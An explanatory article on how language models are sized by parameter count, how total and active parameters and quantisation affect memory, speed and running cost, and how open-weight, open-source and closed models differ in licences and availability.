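# Size Classes of Language Models and the Difference Between Open and Closed Weights

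## What are a model's parameters, and what are its weights?

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, as do most coding assistants. The program is fairly short, and models differ mostly in a very large collection of numbers called parameters. Engineers start the parameters at random values, then run a procedure called training, which repeatedly compares the model's predictions with real text and adjusts the parameters slightly after each comparison. The weights are the file or files that hold all the parameters.

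Parameter counts have grown very quickly. The first transformer, the 2017 design behind nearly all current language models, had 65 million parameters. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion in 2019, and GPT-3 had 175 billion a year later (University of New Mexico, 2026). Amazon's Ergo, announced on 1 December 2026, has 1.1 trillion, according to *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model* (Shivam, 2026).

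A model's size, meaning how many parameters it has, is easy to confuse with who holds its weights, meaning whether anyone can download them or only the developer has a copy. Knowing one doesn't tell you the other. Ergo is large and anyone can download it, but a company can keep a model a hundredth as large to itself.

### What the model computes for each token

The program first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Transformers, the tech behind LLMs* (Sanderson and Sun, 2024) gives the example of "cleverest", which is split into "cle", "ve" and "rest". Each possible token has its own row in a large table of numbers, the embedding table. The program looks up the row for each token in the text, and that row is the list of numbers, or vector, that stands for the token. At this stage the vector for "model" is the same whether the text is about fashion or machine learning.

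Attention adds context to each token's vector. The program multiplies the vector by three tables of parameters to get three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of the tokens before it, and the better the match, the more of that earlier token's value goes into a blend. A fourth table converts the blend back to the original length, and the program adds it to the token's vector. The vector for "model" in "fashion model" then contains information from "fashion".

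The feed-forward step comes next and processes each token separately. The program expands the vector into a longer list, applies a simple nonlinear function, and shrinks the list back. Researchers find this step's contribution harder to explain than attention's. The University of New Mexico's explainer cites interpretability work in which feed-forward layers seem to be dense stores of overlapping features, with few individual units representing any one thing.

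One round of attention and one feed-forward step make up a layer, and a model stacks dozens of layers. After the last layer, an output table turns the final token's vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The program picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

A model applies its parameters to text almost entirely through weighted sums, which is why, as Sanderson and Sun explain, engineers call them weights. Strictly, not all parameters are weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) also lists "biases", constants that some models add to the sums, as parameters. In everyday use, the two words mean the same numbers. It helps to say "parameter" for a single number and "weights" for the file that stores them.

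### Counting the parameters of Qwen3-8B

Anyone with a model's settings can calculate its number of parameters, because the settings determine the shape of the tables. Qwen, the language-model team of the Chinese company Alibaba, publishes the settings of its model Qwen3-8B in a configuration file. The model has a vocabulary of 151,936 entries, vectors of 4,096 numbers, and 36 layers.

The embedding table needs one row per vocabulary entry and one column per number in the vector, so it has 151,936 × 4,096 = 622,329,856 parameters. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives the vocabulary as 151,669 tokens, so 267 rows are spare, but their parameters still count. The output table has the same dimensions. The three smallest Qwen3 models use one table for both jobs, but Qwen3-8B has two separate tables, so its total includes this number twice.

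Attention runs as several parallel "heads". Qwen3-8B has 32 query heads, each 128 numbers wide, for a total width of 4,096, so the query table has 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 parameters. To save space, groups of query heads share keys and values, so there are only 8 key heads and 8 value heads. The key and value tables are each 4,096 × 1,024, or 4,194,304 parameters. The table that converts the blend back has another 16,777,216, which brings attention to 41,943,040 parameters in every layer.

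The feed-forward step expands the vector from 4,096 numbers to 12,288. Qwen uses a variant called SwiGLU, which has three tables of 4,096 × 12,288, or 150,994,944 parameters per layer. Another 8,448 parameters per layer rescale the vectors to keep them in a workable range, and 4,096 more do the same after the last layer.

| Part of the model | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding table | 151,936 × 4,096 | 622,329,856 |
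| Attention | 36 × 41,943,040 | 1,509,949,440 |
| Feed-forward | 36 × 150,994,944 | 5,435,817,984 |
| Rescaling | 36 × 8,448 + 4,096 | 308,224 |
| Output table | 151,936 × 4,096 | 622,329,856 |
| Total | | 8,190,735,360 |

Qwen3-8B has 8.19 billion parameters in total, which Qwen rounds to "8B" in the name. About 66% of them are in the feed-forward tables, 18% in attention and 15% in the two vocabulary tables. These shares vary with the design. The University of New Mexico gives roughly 50% for feed-forward and 38% for attention in a typical mid-sized model. The difference is partly due to the shared keys and values in Qwen3-8B.

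Nothing in this sum depends on training. A copy of Qwen3-8B filled with random numbers also has 8,190,735,360 parameters, and it produces gibberish.

### Why the weights file is the model

Qwen's public download page for the model lists five weight files totaling 16.4 GB. The configuration file and the vocabulary lists add about 16 MB. Each parameter takes two bytes, so the model's 8.19 billion parameters take up 16.38 GB, which is almost the entire download.

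Apart from the weights, everything needed to run a model is generic and free. In February 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published a single file of about 200 lines that trains and runs a small model of the same family as GPT, according to *microgpt demystifying llms*. In a workshop from AI Engineer, a conference series for developers, participants load GPT-2's smallest version into a web browser as about 1.5 GB of plain number tables and run it without an internet connection. IBM's *What does AI look like?* (2026), a guide for lay readers, says that the numbers in GPT-3's tables "are the model". These numbers stay fixed once the developer releases the model, and the model uses the same ones to process every user's question.

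For practical purposes, whoever has the weights has the model, and can run or alter it without asking the developer. But the weights do not include the product built around the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing.

### Dense models and mixtures of experts

Qwen3-8B is a dense model, meaning that it uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model has many feed-forward blocks, called experts, in a layer where a dense model has one. For each token, a small extra table called the router produces a score for every expert, and the program runs only the few with the highest scores.

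Suppose a dense model has 10 layers. Its embedding and output tables hold 1 billion parameters in total, and each layer has 0.1 billion in attention and 0.2 billion in its feed-forward block. The model has 1 + 10 × (0.1 + 0.2) = 4 billion parameters and uses all of them for each token. Now suppose each layer instead has eight feed-forward blocks of the same size, and the model uses two of them per token. The router is small enough to ignore. This model has 1 + 10 × (0.1 + 8 × 0.2) = 18 billion total parameters, but only 1 + 10 × (0.1 + 2 × 0.2) = 6 billion are active, meaning used for a given token. In a dense model the total and active counts are equal.

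The computer has to keep all 18 billion parameters in memory, because the next token may need different experts. The amount of arithmetic for each token, and much of the running cost, depends on the 6 billion parameters that the token uses.

Qwen puts both counts in its models' names. In the *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024), "57B-A14B" means 57 billion parameters in total and 14 billion active, so the invented model would be an 18B-A6B. Other developers give only the total, as OpenAI does with GPT-OSS-20B. *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (2026) gives that model's counts as 20.9 billion total and 3.6 billion active, and those of Qwen3-30B-A3B as 30.5 billion and 3.3 billion. The Qwen model has 128 experts in each layer and uses 8 per token. Shivam reports that 55 billion of the 1.1 trillion parameters in Ergo are active, or 5%.

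A single parameter count can therefore mislead. Qwen3-30B-A3B needs nearly four times as much memory as Qwen3-8B at the same precision but well under half the arithmetic per token, so which model is larger depends on whether one is comparing memory or computation.

### Quantisation, fine-tuning, distillation and training compute

Quantisation stores each parameter in fewer bits without changing the number of parameters. Qwen published Qwen3-8B at 16 bits per parameter; at 4 bits, the weights shrink from 16.4 GB to about 4.1 GB. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the usual methods also store a scaling factor for each small group of parameters, which makes the file slightly larger. Rounding reduces quality somewhat, but according to the University of New Mexico, good 4-bit methods preserve most of a model's capability.

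Fine-tuning is further training that changes the behaviour of a finished model. Developers use it to turn a model that only continues text into one that answers questions, and anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model for their own purposes. Qwen also offers the version of Qwen3-8B from before fine-tuning, and its five weight files are the same sizes as those of the final version. Fine-tuning changed the values of the parameters but not their number. One model can therefore exist as several sets of weights, and the NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, distinguishes pre-trained weights, weights saved partway through training and fine-tuned weights.

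Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Qwen did this with most of the Qwen3 family, including the 8B model. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, the team first trained the students on the teachers' answers. The students then wrote their own answers, and the team trained them to match a larger Qwen3 model's probabilities for each next token more closely. Early experiments suggested that this method needs about a tenth of the computing time of the full training process it replaces. The first phase requires only the teacher's answers, not its weights, so distillation can transfer the abilities of a model that nobody outside the company can download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples.

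Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, each an addition or a multiplication). A common rule of thumb is six FLOP per active parameter for every token of training text: two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. Qwen trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. For the 8B model, that gives 6 × 8.19 billion × 36 trillion, or about 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, before any fine-tuning. The same calculation for Qwen3-235B-A22B, which has 22 billion active parameters, gives about 4.8 × 10²⁴. The larger model has 29 times as many total parameters, but by this estimate its training used less than three times the compute.

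### Terms for size and release

A size class is a band of parameter counts, such as "small" or "large", used to group models. An open-weight model is one whose weights the public can download, whatever the licence and whether or not the developer publishes the training data. An open-source model is an open-weight model that also meets a stated definition covering its licence, its code and information on its training data, though people still disagree about what that definition should require. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and others can use the model only through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets programs send requests to a model running on someone else's computers. Qwen3 and Ergo are open-weight models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 are closed.

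Safeguards are measures against harmful use. Some are part of the parameters, as when a developer trains a model to refuse certain requests. Others, such as filters on the model's inputs and outputs, run on the provider's computers and are not included when someone downloads the weights.

Lag is the number of months between a closed model reaching some level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. Marginal risk is the added risk from a release, compared with what people could already do with existing models and tools. A new open-weight model adds little marginal risk if it is no more useful to an attacker than those already online, however capable it is.

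## How are language models sorted into size classes?

Benchmarking companies, researchers and developers each set their own boundaries between size classes, and no standards body has defined common ones. The boundaries shift as developers release bigger models. Even with the same boundaries, two people can put a mixture-of-experts model in different classes if one counts total parameters and the other counts only active ones.

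### The schemes in use

Artificial Analysis, an independent company that benchmarks AI models, sorts open-weight models into four bands by total parameters. Its *Comparisons of Tiny Open Source AI Models (≤4B)* covers the lowest band, "tiny" models with up to 4 billion parameters. Models with 4 to 40 billion are "small", those with 40 to 150 billion are "medium", and those with more than 150 billion are "large".

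The scheme is easy to apply because it needs only a published parameter count, but the top class is very wide. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* groups Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 180 billion parameters, with Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which has 2.8 trillion, more than 15 times as many.

Researchers disagree on the upper size limit for a "small language model". *Small Language Models* (Lu et al., 2024), a survey, covers models with 100 million to 5 billion parameters. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak et al., 2025), a paper from the chip company NVIDIA, defines a small model as one that fits on an ordinary consumer device and responds fast enough to be useful to one person. The NVIDIA researchers considered most models under 10 billion parameters small by this definition in 2025. A 7-billion-parameter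 model is therefore small for them and for Artificial Analysis, but too big for Lu et al.'s survey. The NVIDIA limit should rise as phones and laptops gain memory.

Developers' own labels mostly rank models within one company's range. Mistral's Medium 3.5, with 128 billion parameters, falls in Artificial Analysis's medium band, but Artificial Analysis's *Comparison of Open Source Models* lists Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small at 594 billion. DeepSeek (2026) introduced its 552-billion-parameter V4.1 Flash as "the smallest model in our new architecture family".

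The size labels of closed models indicate price and speed, because developers rarely publish parameter counts. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 alongside "mini" and "nano" versions, and charged $1.25, $0.25 and $0.05 respectively per million input tokens. Google sells its Flash and Flash-Lite models as fast and cheap. Simon Willison (2026), in *9 posts tagged “artificial-analysis”*, quotes a September 2025 test by Artificial Analysis in which Flash-Lite produced about 887 tokens per second, the fastest of any closed model the company had tested. He writes that the size of a more recent OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, is unknown but presumably far above 27 billion parameters. A cheap, fast model probably has fewer active parameters than an expensive one from the same company, but its label doesn't show how many.

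The European Open Source AI Index, a university project that grades models on openness, sorts them into three classes by performance rather than parameter count (Kalra, 2025). "Latest" contains the current top models, "Full" contains good general-purpose ones, and "Limited" contains small specialised models and old ones such as Google's BERT. These classes help people choose a model, but they need regular updating and don't show what computer a model needs.

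### How "large" has moved since 2019

GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, was among the largest language models in 2019, but Artificial Analysis would now class it as tiny. Liquid AI's LFM3-1.7B and IBM's Granite 4.2 3B are both larger than GPT-2 and still fall in this lowest class. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, would only just count as large.

The largest models have grown especially fast since mid-2025. Willison described Kimi K2, which Moonshot released in July 2025 with 1 trillion parameters, as one of the largest open-weight models. A year later, the largest Chinese models were Meituan's LongCat-2.0 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion each, according to Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model*. Moonshot then released Kimi K3 with 2.8 trillion, which it describes in Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* as the first open model in the "3T class", a new class.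 K3.1 Pro, which followed in the autumn, also has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly 1,900 times as many as GPT-2.

Most of the growth in model size since GPT-3 has been in total parameters. K3.1 Pro has 16 times as many parameters as GPT-3 but uses only 104 billion of them per token. That is fewer than GPT-3 used, since GPT-3 was a dense model and used all of its parameters for every token.

### Total parameters or active parameters

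Artificial Analysis sorts models into size classes by total parameters. If the same limits were applied to active parameters, most of the mixture-of-experts models would drop a class or more. The counts below come from its comparisons, including *Comparisons of Medium Open Source AI Models (40B-150B)* and *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)*.

| Model | Total parameters | Class by total | Active parameters | Class by active |
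|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | Large | 104 billion | Medium |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 552 billion | Large | 16 billion | Small |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 180 billion | Large | 6 billion | Small |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 117 billion | Medium | 5.1 billion | Small |
| Qwen3.6 35B A3B | 36 billion | Small | 3 billion | Tiny |
| Qwen3.8 27B (dense) | 27 billion | Small | 27 billion | Small |

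DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has 20 times as many total parameters as Qwen3.8 27B but uses fewer parameters for each token.

DeepSeek also gives two active parameter counts for V4.1 Flash, 8 billion for input and 16 billion for output. *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a guide from the makers of vLLM, a free program for running models on servers, explains that the first 20 of the model's 40 layers are enough to read a prompt, so vLLM runs the other 20 only when the model is writing the answer. Both counts fall in the small band, so either gives the same size class, but the choice affects estimates of running costs.

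A model's total parameter count depends on which parts it includes. DeepSeek's figure of 552 billion for V4.1 Flash covers the experts, the attention tables and the embeddings. It leaves out two lookup tables, called Engram memory, and a small extra model of about 14 billion parameters that speeds up writing. Each table has about 384 million rows of 256 numbers, which the program looks up using runs of two to four tokens, and together the tables have 196.6 billion parameters. DeepSeek learned all of these numbers in training, and the count for Qwen3-8B includes its embedding table, which is also a lookup table. Counting the omitted parts the same way gives V4.1 Flash roughly 760 billion parameters, about as many as GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z AI, which Artificial Analysis lists at 753 billion. V4.1 Flash is large by either count, but its place in a ranking by size would change.

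Which parameter count to use depends on the purpose. For K3.1 Pro, the 2.8 trillion count is useful for working out how much memory a computer needs to run the model, and the 104 billion count is useful for estimating the arithmetic behind each answer. Lawmakers who write a limit in parameters also have to choose which count it applies to.

### How much memory a model needs

The memory needed for a model's weights is a short calculation:

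memory in bytes = total parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

The weights of Qwen3.8 27B take up 54 GB at 16 bits per parameter (27 billion × 16 ÷ 8 bytes) and 13.5 GB at 4 bits. The weights of K3.1 Pro take up 1.4 TB at 4 bits.

Real files are somewhat larger than the 4-bit formula gives. The cloud company Hyperstack downloaded Kimi K3 and measured its weights at 1,561 GB, 11% above the formula. *Serving Kimi K2.6 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, a guide from the Bulgarian supercomputing centre Discoverer, gives 594 GB for the 4-bit version of a model with about 1 trillion parameters, against 500 GB by the formula. This is mainly because developers rarely store everything at 4 bits. In the 511 GB file for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, only the experts are at 4 bits. The attention and Engram tables are at 8 bits and the embedding table is at 16, and the file also has 23.6 billion scaling factors.

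The computer also needs memory for the KV cache, which stores the keys and values that attention uses from all earlier tokens, so the program doesn't have to recalculate them for each new token. In Qwen3-8B, each of the 36 layers produces a key and a value of 1,024 numbers each for every token. At 2 bytes per number, that is 36 × 2 × 1,024 × 2 = 147,456 bytes per token. A conversation of 30,000 tokens takes up 4.4 GB, more than the model's weights do at 4 bits. Someone who picks a computer based only on the size of the weights can run out of memory partway through a long document.

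Newer designs have made the KV cache much smaller. In DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, only four layers produce a compressed cache, and the rest read from it. According to vLLM's guide, the cache takes about 890 bytes per token, less than a hundredth of the figure for Qwen3-8B, so a prompt of a million tokens takes up less than 1 GB. The hardware this model needs therefore depends on the size of its weights. vLLM multiplies the file size by 1.2 to allow for everything else, which gives a minimum of 614 GB. Discoverer's guide puts the requirement for Kimi K2.6 at about 640 GB, or 8% more than the size of its file.

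Servers usually run models on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many multiplications at once and have their own fast memory. All the experts need to be in that memory, but the Engram tables don't, because the program reads only a few of their rows per token. vLLM can move the tables to the server's ordinary memory, which is slower and cheaper, without changing the model's output. With the tables there, V4.1 Flash runs on four NVIDIA H200 GPUs with 141 GB of memory each.

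### What hardware each class needs

The table shows the formula's results for the four bands at 4 bits per parameter. Each row lists the smallest machine that normally suits the class. The machine also needs room for the KV cache.

| Class | Weights at 4 bits | Machine | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | Up to 2 GB | Phone | K2 Horizon 3.7B: 1.9 GB |
| Small | 2 to 20 GB | Laptop or home graphics card | Qwen3.8 27B: 13.5 GB |
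| Medium | 20 to 75 GB | One data-centre GPU | GPT-OSS-120B: 58.5 GB |
| Large | Over 75 GB | Server with several GPUs, or a cluster | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 1.4 TB |

Recent phones typically have 8 to 16 GB of memory, which the model shares with the operating system and other apps, leaving enough for a tiny model. Qwen3.8 27B takes up 13.5 GB, which is less than the total memory of a 16 GB laptop but too much for it in practice. A laptop with 32 GB can run it comfortably. Home graphics cards commonly have between 8 and 32 GB. When OpenAI released GPT-OSS in August 2025, Artificial Analysis called the 20B version the most intelligent model that could run on a consumer GPU, and the 120B version the most intelligent that could run on a single H100, a data-centre GPU with 80 GB.

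Models in the large band need different amounts of hardware. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, at 180 billion parameters, needs about 90 GB at 4 bits and could fit on a single H200. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fits on a server with eight H200s, which has 1,128 GB in total, with plenty of room left for the KV cache.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is close to the limit of what one server can hold. According to news.at's *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, it is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so hardware figures for K3 should also apply to it. The weights take up 1,561 GB, more than the 1,432 GB of GPU memory that AWS's *Amazon EC2 P6e UltraServers and P6 instances* lists for a server with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. A server with eight of the newer B300s has 2,144 GB. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) says that K3 "can barely fit" on that server and needs at least 16 B200s. Hyperstack ran K3 on 32 of the older H100s, which vLLM doesn't recommend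 for it.

Running a model requires at least enough memory to hold it. Each user's conversation also needs its own KV cache, so a company with many users needs more machines. vLLM's *Kimi K3* recommends several servers for production traffic, and NVIDIA's *Kimi K3* includes set-ups with up to 48 GPUs. Models that need this much hardware are in the cluster tier, which depends partly on a model's size and partly on how many people use it.

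The size classes are also loose for the largest models. In November 2025 the developer Awni Hannun ran Kimi K2 Thinking, which has 1 trillion parameters, on two Mac desktops with 512 GB of memory each. The model generated about 15 tokens per second, which is faster than most people read.

### Why active parameters set the speed

To produce one token for one user, a processor has to fetch every active parameter from memory and multiply by it. Processors can usually multiply faster than their memory can deliver the numbers, so the fetching sets the limit:

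maximum tokens per second = memory speed ÷ (active parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8)

GPT-OSS-120B has 117 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion of them for each token. At 4 bits per parameter, a GPU has to read 2.55 GB per token, so an H200, which reads 4.8 TB per second, can generate at most about 1,900 tokens per second. A dense model with the same total number of parameters would also fit on an H200, but the GPU would have to read all 58.5 GB for each token, which limits it to about 82 tokens per second. Real speeds are well below these limits, but the first limit is about 23 times the second.

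The same calculation explains how two Macs could run a trillion-parameter model. Kimi K2 Thinking has 32 billion active parameters, or 16 GB at 4 bits, so at 15 tokens per second the machines were reading about 240 GB per second. A dense trillion-parameter model would have to read 500 GB per token, so at that rate it would write one token about every two seconds.

Speeds on commercial services follow active parameters only loosely. Artificial Analysis lists about 175 tokens per second for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 62 for Qwen3.8 27B and 35 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which have 16, 27 and 104 billion active parameters respectively. But it lists 142 for Mistral Medium 3.5 and gives no separate active count, which suggests a dense model using all 128 billion parameters. Speed also depends on which GPUs a company uses and how many users share them, and these choices can matter more than the model's design.

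Software can also get more tokens out of each pass through the weights by using speculative decoding. A much smaller model drafts the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in one pass, keeping those it accepts. vLLM reports that this raised Kimi K3's speed for a single user from 118 to 370 tokens per second on 16 GPUs. The gain depends on how predictable the text is. K3 accepted about 4.7 tokens per pass in coding and similar tasks, and about 2.6 in creative writing.

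### What the largest models cost to run

Renting hardware for the smaller size classes is fairly cheap. In May 2026, Nebius' *AI Cloud pricing* listed an H100, which is enough to run GPT-OSS-120B, at $4.50 an hour. It listed an H200 at $5.40 an hour, so the eight-GPU server for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost $43.20 an hour.

Kimi K3.1 Pro needs eight B300s, whose rental price varies a lot by provider and contract. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) listed a market rate of $10.85 per GPU per hour on 28 November, which is $86.80 an hour for the server, or about $63,000 a month. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* listed $112.32 an hour in August, or about $82,000 a month. Spheron (2026) offered eight B300s for $53.92 an hour in November, but as a spot rental, a cheaper kind that the provider can usually end at short notice. The alternative,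 32 H100s, cost $64 an hour when Hyperstack tried it in July.

These prices have moved quickly, so a monthly figure can soon be out of date. Between January and the autumn of 2026, rents rose 120% for the B200 and 160% for the H200, according to figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Contract prices for B300s then fell 10% in November, the research firm SemiAnalysis reported in IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'*.

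Whether renting makes sense depends mainly on how many tokens the server produces. Moonshot charges $10 per million output tokens for K3.1 Pro through its own API, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. At $86.80 an hour, a rented server would have to generate 8.7 million tokens an hour, or about 2,400 per second, to match that price, counting only output tokens. A single user gets a few hundred tokens per second at best. An organisation with a few users will pay much more to run the model itself than to use the API, even though the weights are free to download.

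## What makes a model open or closed, and how does that differ from its size?

A model's openness depends on who can get a copy of its weights, what they may do with them, and how much they can find out about how the developer made them. Its size is a property of the weights themselves and doesn't depend on who has them. Moonshot sells access to Kimi K3.1 Pro through an API and also publishes the weights, so a customer can pay by the token or rent a server and run the model there. OpenAI does not publish the weights of GPT-6 Astra, so its customers don't have that choice.

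### The steps from closed to open

Every model starts out available only to its developer, and some are never released. Developers sometimes give a few outsiders access before a launch. Alibaba opened a limited preview of its Qwen4-Max model on 11 November 2026, five days before the general release, according to Stan (2026) in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*.

Most people use closed models through an app or an API. The provider can filter their requests, replace the model with a newer version or stop offering it. Amazon, for example, sells access to its Nova models only through its cloud service, AWS, according to ABC Money's *Amazon launches Ergo, a 1.1 trillion-parameter open AI model*.

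Some providers also sell fine-tuning through an API. The customer uploads examples, and the provider trains a copy of the model on them. The customer can then send requests to that copy, but its weights stay on the provider's computers. Amazon's Nova Forge goes further by letting companies add their own data while the model is still in training. Reddit used it to build a model for moderating posts, according to The Decoder's *Amazon's Nova 2 undercuts OpenAI and Google on price*. Reddit still depends on Amazon to run the model.

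Publishing the weights lets outsiders run and alter the model themselves. The licence determines what they may lawfully do with it. A restrictive licence sets conditions on who may use the model or for what purposes, while a permissive one allows almost anything.

Developers also choose which version to publish. The base model, which is the version before fine-tuning, is useful to people who want to build their own chatbot. Blankvoort and Dingemanse (2025), in a guide for the European Open Source AI Index, explain that turning a base model into a chat model takes far less computing power than training the base model, which means many more groups can do it. Qwen published both versions of Qwen3-8B. OpenAI published only the fine-tuned version of GPT-OSS, and the index lists its base model as "unspecified".

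The most open releases, such as Apertus, a Swiss model with 70 billion parameters, include the training code and data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes how a public consortium trained the model on public supercomputers and released all of it. Outsiders can use the data to check which texts the model learned from and, with enough computing power, train it again without some of them.

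### What counts as open source

The Open Source Initiative, a US nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a separate definition for AI in October 2024. Under this definition, people must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. These four freedoms come from the free-software movement.

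Someone who wants to modify ordinary software needs its source code, because the finished program is hard to edit. For a machine-learning system, the Open Source Initiative asks for the parameters, the complete code used to train and run the system, and "data information" detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer must describe all the training data, including any it cannot share, and explain where the data came from and how the team selected, labelled and filtered it. The developer must also list where to get the public data and any data that other companies sell.

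A developer can meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI without releasing the training data. The Initiative's announcement, *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, is more demanding than the definition itself and lists "all legally shareable data" among the things a developer must provide. The Initiative says it doesn't require all the data because the law doesn't allow developers to distribute some of it.

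The Free Software Foundation, which wrote the original four freedoms, disagrees, arguing that a machine-learning application is free only if its training data is free as well. Under the Initiative's definition, a model trained on hospital records could be open source if the developer described the records in enough detail. The Foundation accepts that there can be good moral reasons to keep medical records private, but still wouldn't call the model free. The disagreement is over whether people need to be able to rebuild the same model or only a similar one.

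Few well-known models meet even the Initiative's requirement. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none came with the "data recipe" that the Initiative asks for. When the Initiative tested its definition on existing models in 2024, a few met it, including Pythia from the nonprofit EleutherAI and OLMo from the research institute Ai2, which are both much less widely used than Qwen or Kimi.

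Companies can publish less about their models than people want to know. In July 2026, Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, said of AI models that "people want to know what is the data that goes into it" (Fortune, 2026). In December, Amazon released Ergo without its training data or code, according to International Business Times' *Why Jeff Bezos Is Cheering as Amazon Gives Away Ergo*. The licence also forbids people from using Ergo to reconstruct the training data.

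Companies use the terms loosely. In its model catalogue, NVIDIA describes GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, as open-source because of its MIT licence. Zhipu hasn't published the data information the Initiative requires, so GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model with a permissive licence. Amazon uses the more accurate "open-weights" in its launch post for Ergo, as does Moonshot for Kimi K3.

### The licences of GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and Ergo

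Zhipu, also known as Z AI, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 under the MIT licence. The model has 744 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active, according to Zhipu AI's *GLM-5*. The licence lets anyone use, copy, change and sell the work as long as they keep the copyright notice, and the developer gives no warranty.

Moonshot and Amazon both wrote their own licences, which allow commercial use and fine-tuning but add conditions.

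| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Amazon Ergo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | MIT | Moonshot's own | Amazon's own |
| Selling access to the model | No conditions | Separate agreement if group revenue exceeds $20 million in 12 months | Separate agreement if group revenue exceeds $20 million in 12 months |
| Displaying the model's name | No | Yes, in products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue | No |
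| Limits on purpose | None | Use must be lawful | Acceptable use policy |

Moonshot has tightened its licence terms over time. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under the MIT licence with one addition, the rule about displaying the name. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, notes that the K3 licence is no longer described as a modified MIT licence and adds the condition on selling access.

That condition covers companies that run a "Model as a Service" business, meaning one that gives outsiders access to a language model with meaningful control over its inputs, parameters or training data. Suppose a software group earns $500 million a year and one small subsidiary sells access to language models. Under the Moonshot AI licence, the group needs an agreement before it uses K3 for any commercial purpose, even in a product unrelated to the subsidiary. Staff can use K3 internally without an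 agreement, and so can customers of Moonshot's own products and certified partners. A company that only builds K3 into a feature of its own app doesn't need an agreement, because it isn't running a Model as a Service business.

The newsletter Interconnected reports that almost all the cloud companies that resell models earn more than $20 million, and it expects Moonshot to get a share of their revenue from K3. The weights stay free for most users, but the companies most likely to make money from selling access have to negotiate. Moonshot needs to recover the cost of training such a large model, and it may soon go public.

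Ergo's revenue limit works in a similar way. *Amazon Ergo* (2026), from the German news site KIberblick, explains that the limit counts the whole group's revenue, not only what the group earns from Ergo, but applies only to companies that host the model for others. The acceptable use policy, which the article also covers, forbids users from deliberately bypassing the model's safeguards and requires human oversight when they use Ergo for consequential decisions about credit, medicine, employment or legal matters. These restrictions on use, like the rule that some companies need an agreement, conflict with the Initiative's first freedom, to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, so publishing Ergo's data and code would not make it open source under the current licence.

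The terms can also depend on how someone accesses the model. Customers who use Kimi through the data company Databricks may not use the models or their outputs to build or distil a competing AI system. Moonshot's licence for people who download the K3 weights has no such rule.

A licence gives a developer grounds to sue people who break its terms, but it doesn't physically stop them. The day after Amazon released Ergo, KIberblick found versions without the model's safeguards on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Using these versions breaches the licence, but people can still download them.

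### Size and availability in one table

The table uses Artificial Analysis's size classes, but counts tiny models as small and leaves out the medium class.

| | Public weights | Closed weights |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Qwen3.8 27B (27 billion)<br>GPT-OSS-20B (20.9 billion)<br>Granite 4.2 3B (3 billion) | Claude Haiku 5.5 (undisclosed)<br>Gemini Nano (3.25 billion in its larger 2023 version) |
| Large | Kimi K3.1 Pro (2.8 trillion)<br>Amazon Ergo (1.1 trillion)<br>Mistral Large 4 (1 trillion) | GPT-6 Astra (undisclosed)<br>Claude Opus 5.5 (undisclosed)<br>Qwen4-Max (2.4 trillion) |

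Open and closed models both come in small and large sizes, though only price and branding suggest the size class of most closed ones. Anthropic sells Claude Haiku 5.5 as its small model, but it could have well over 40 billion parameters, and outside estimates of closed models' sizes vary widely.

A developer can publish a model's size without releasing its weights. Alibaba has disclosed that Qwen4-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, but it offers the model only through its own API and apps.

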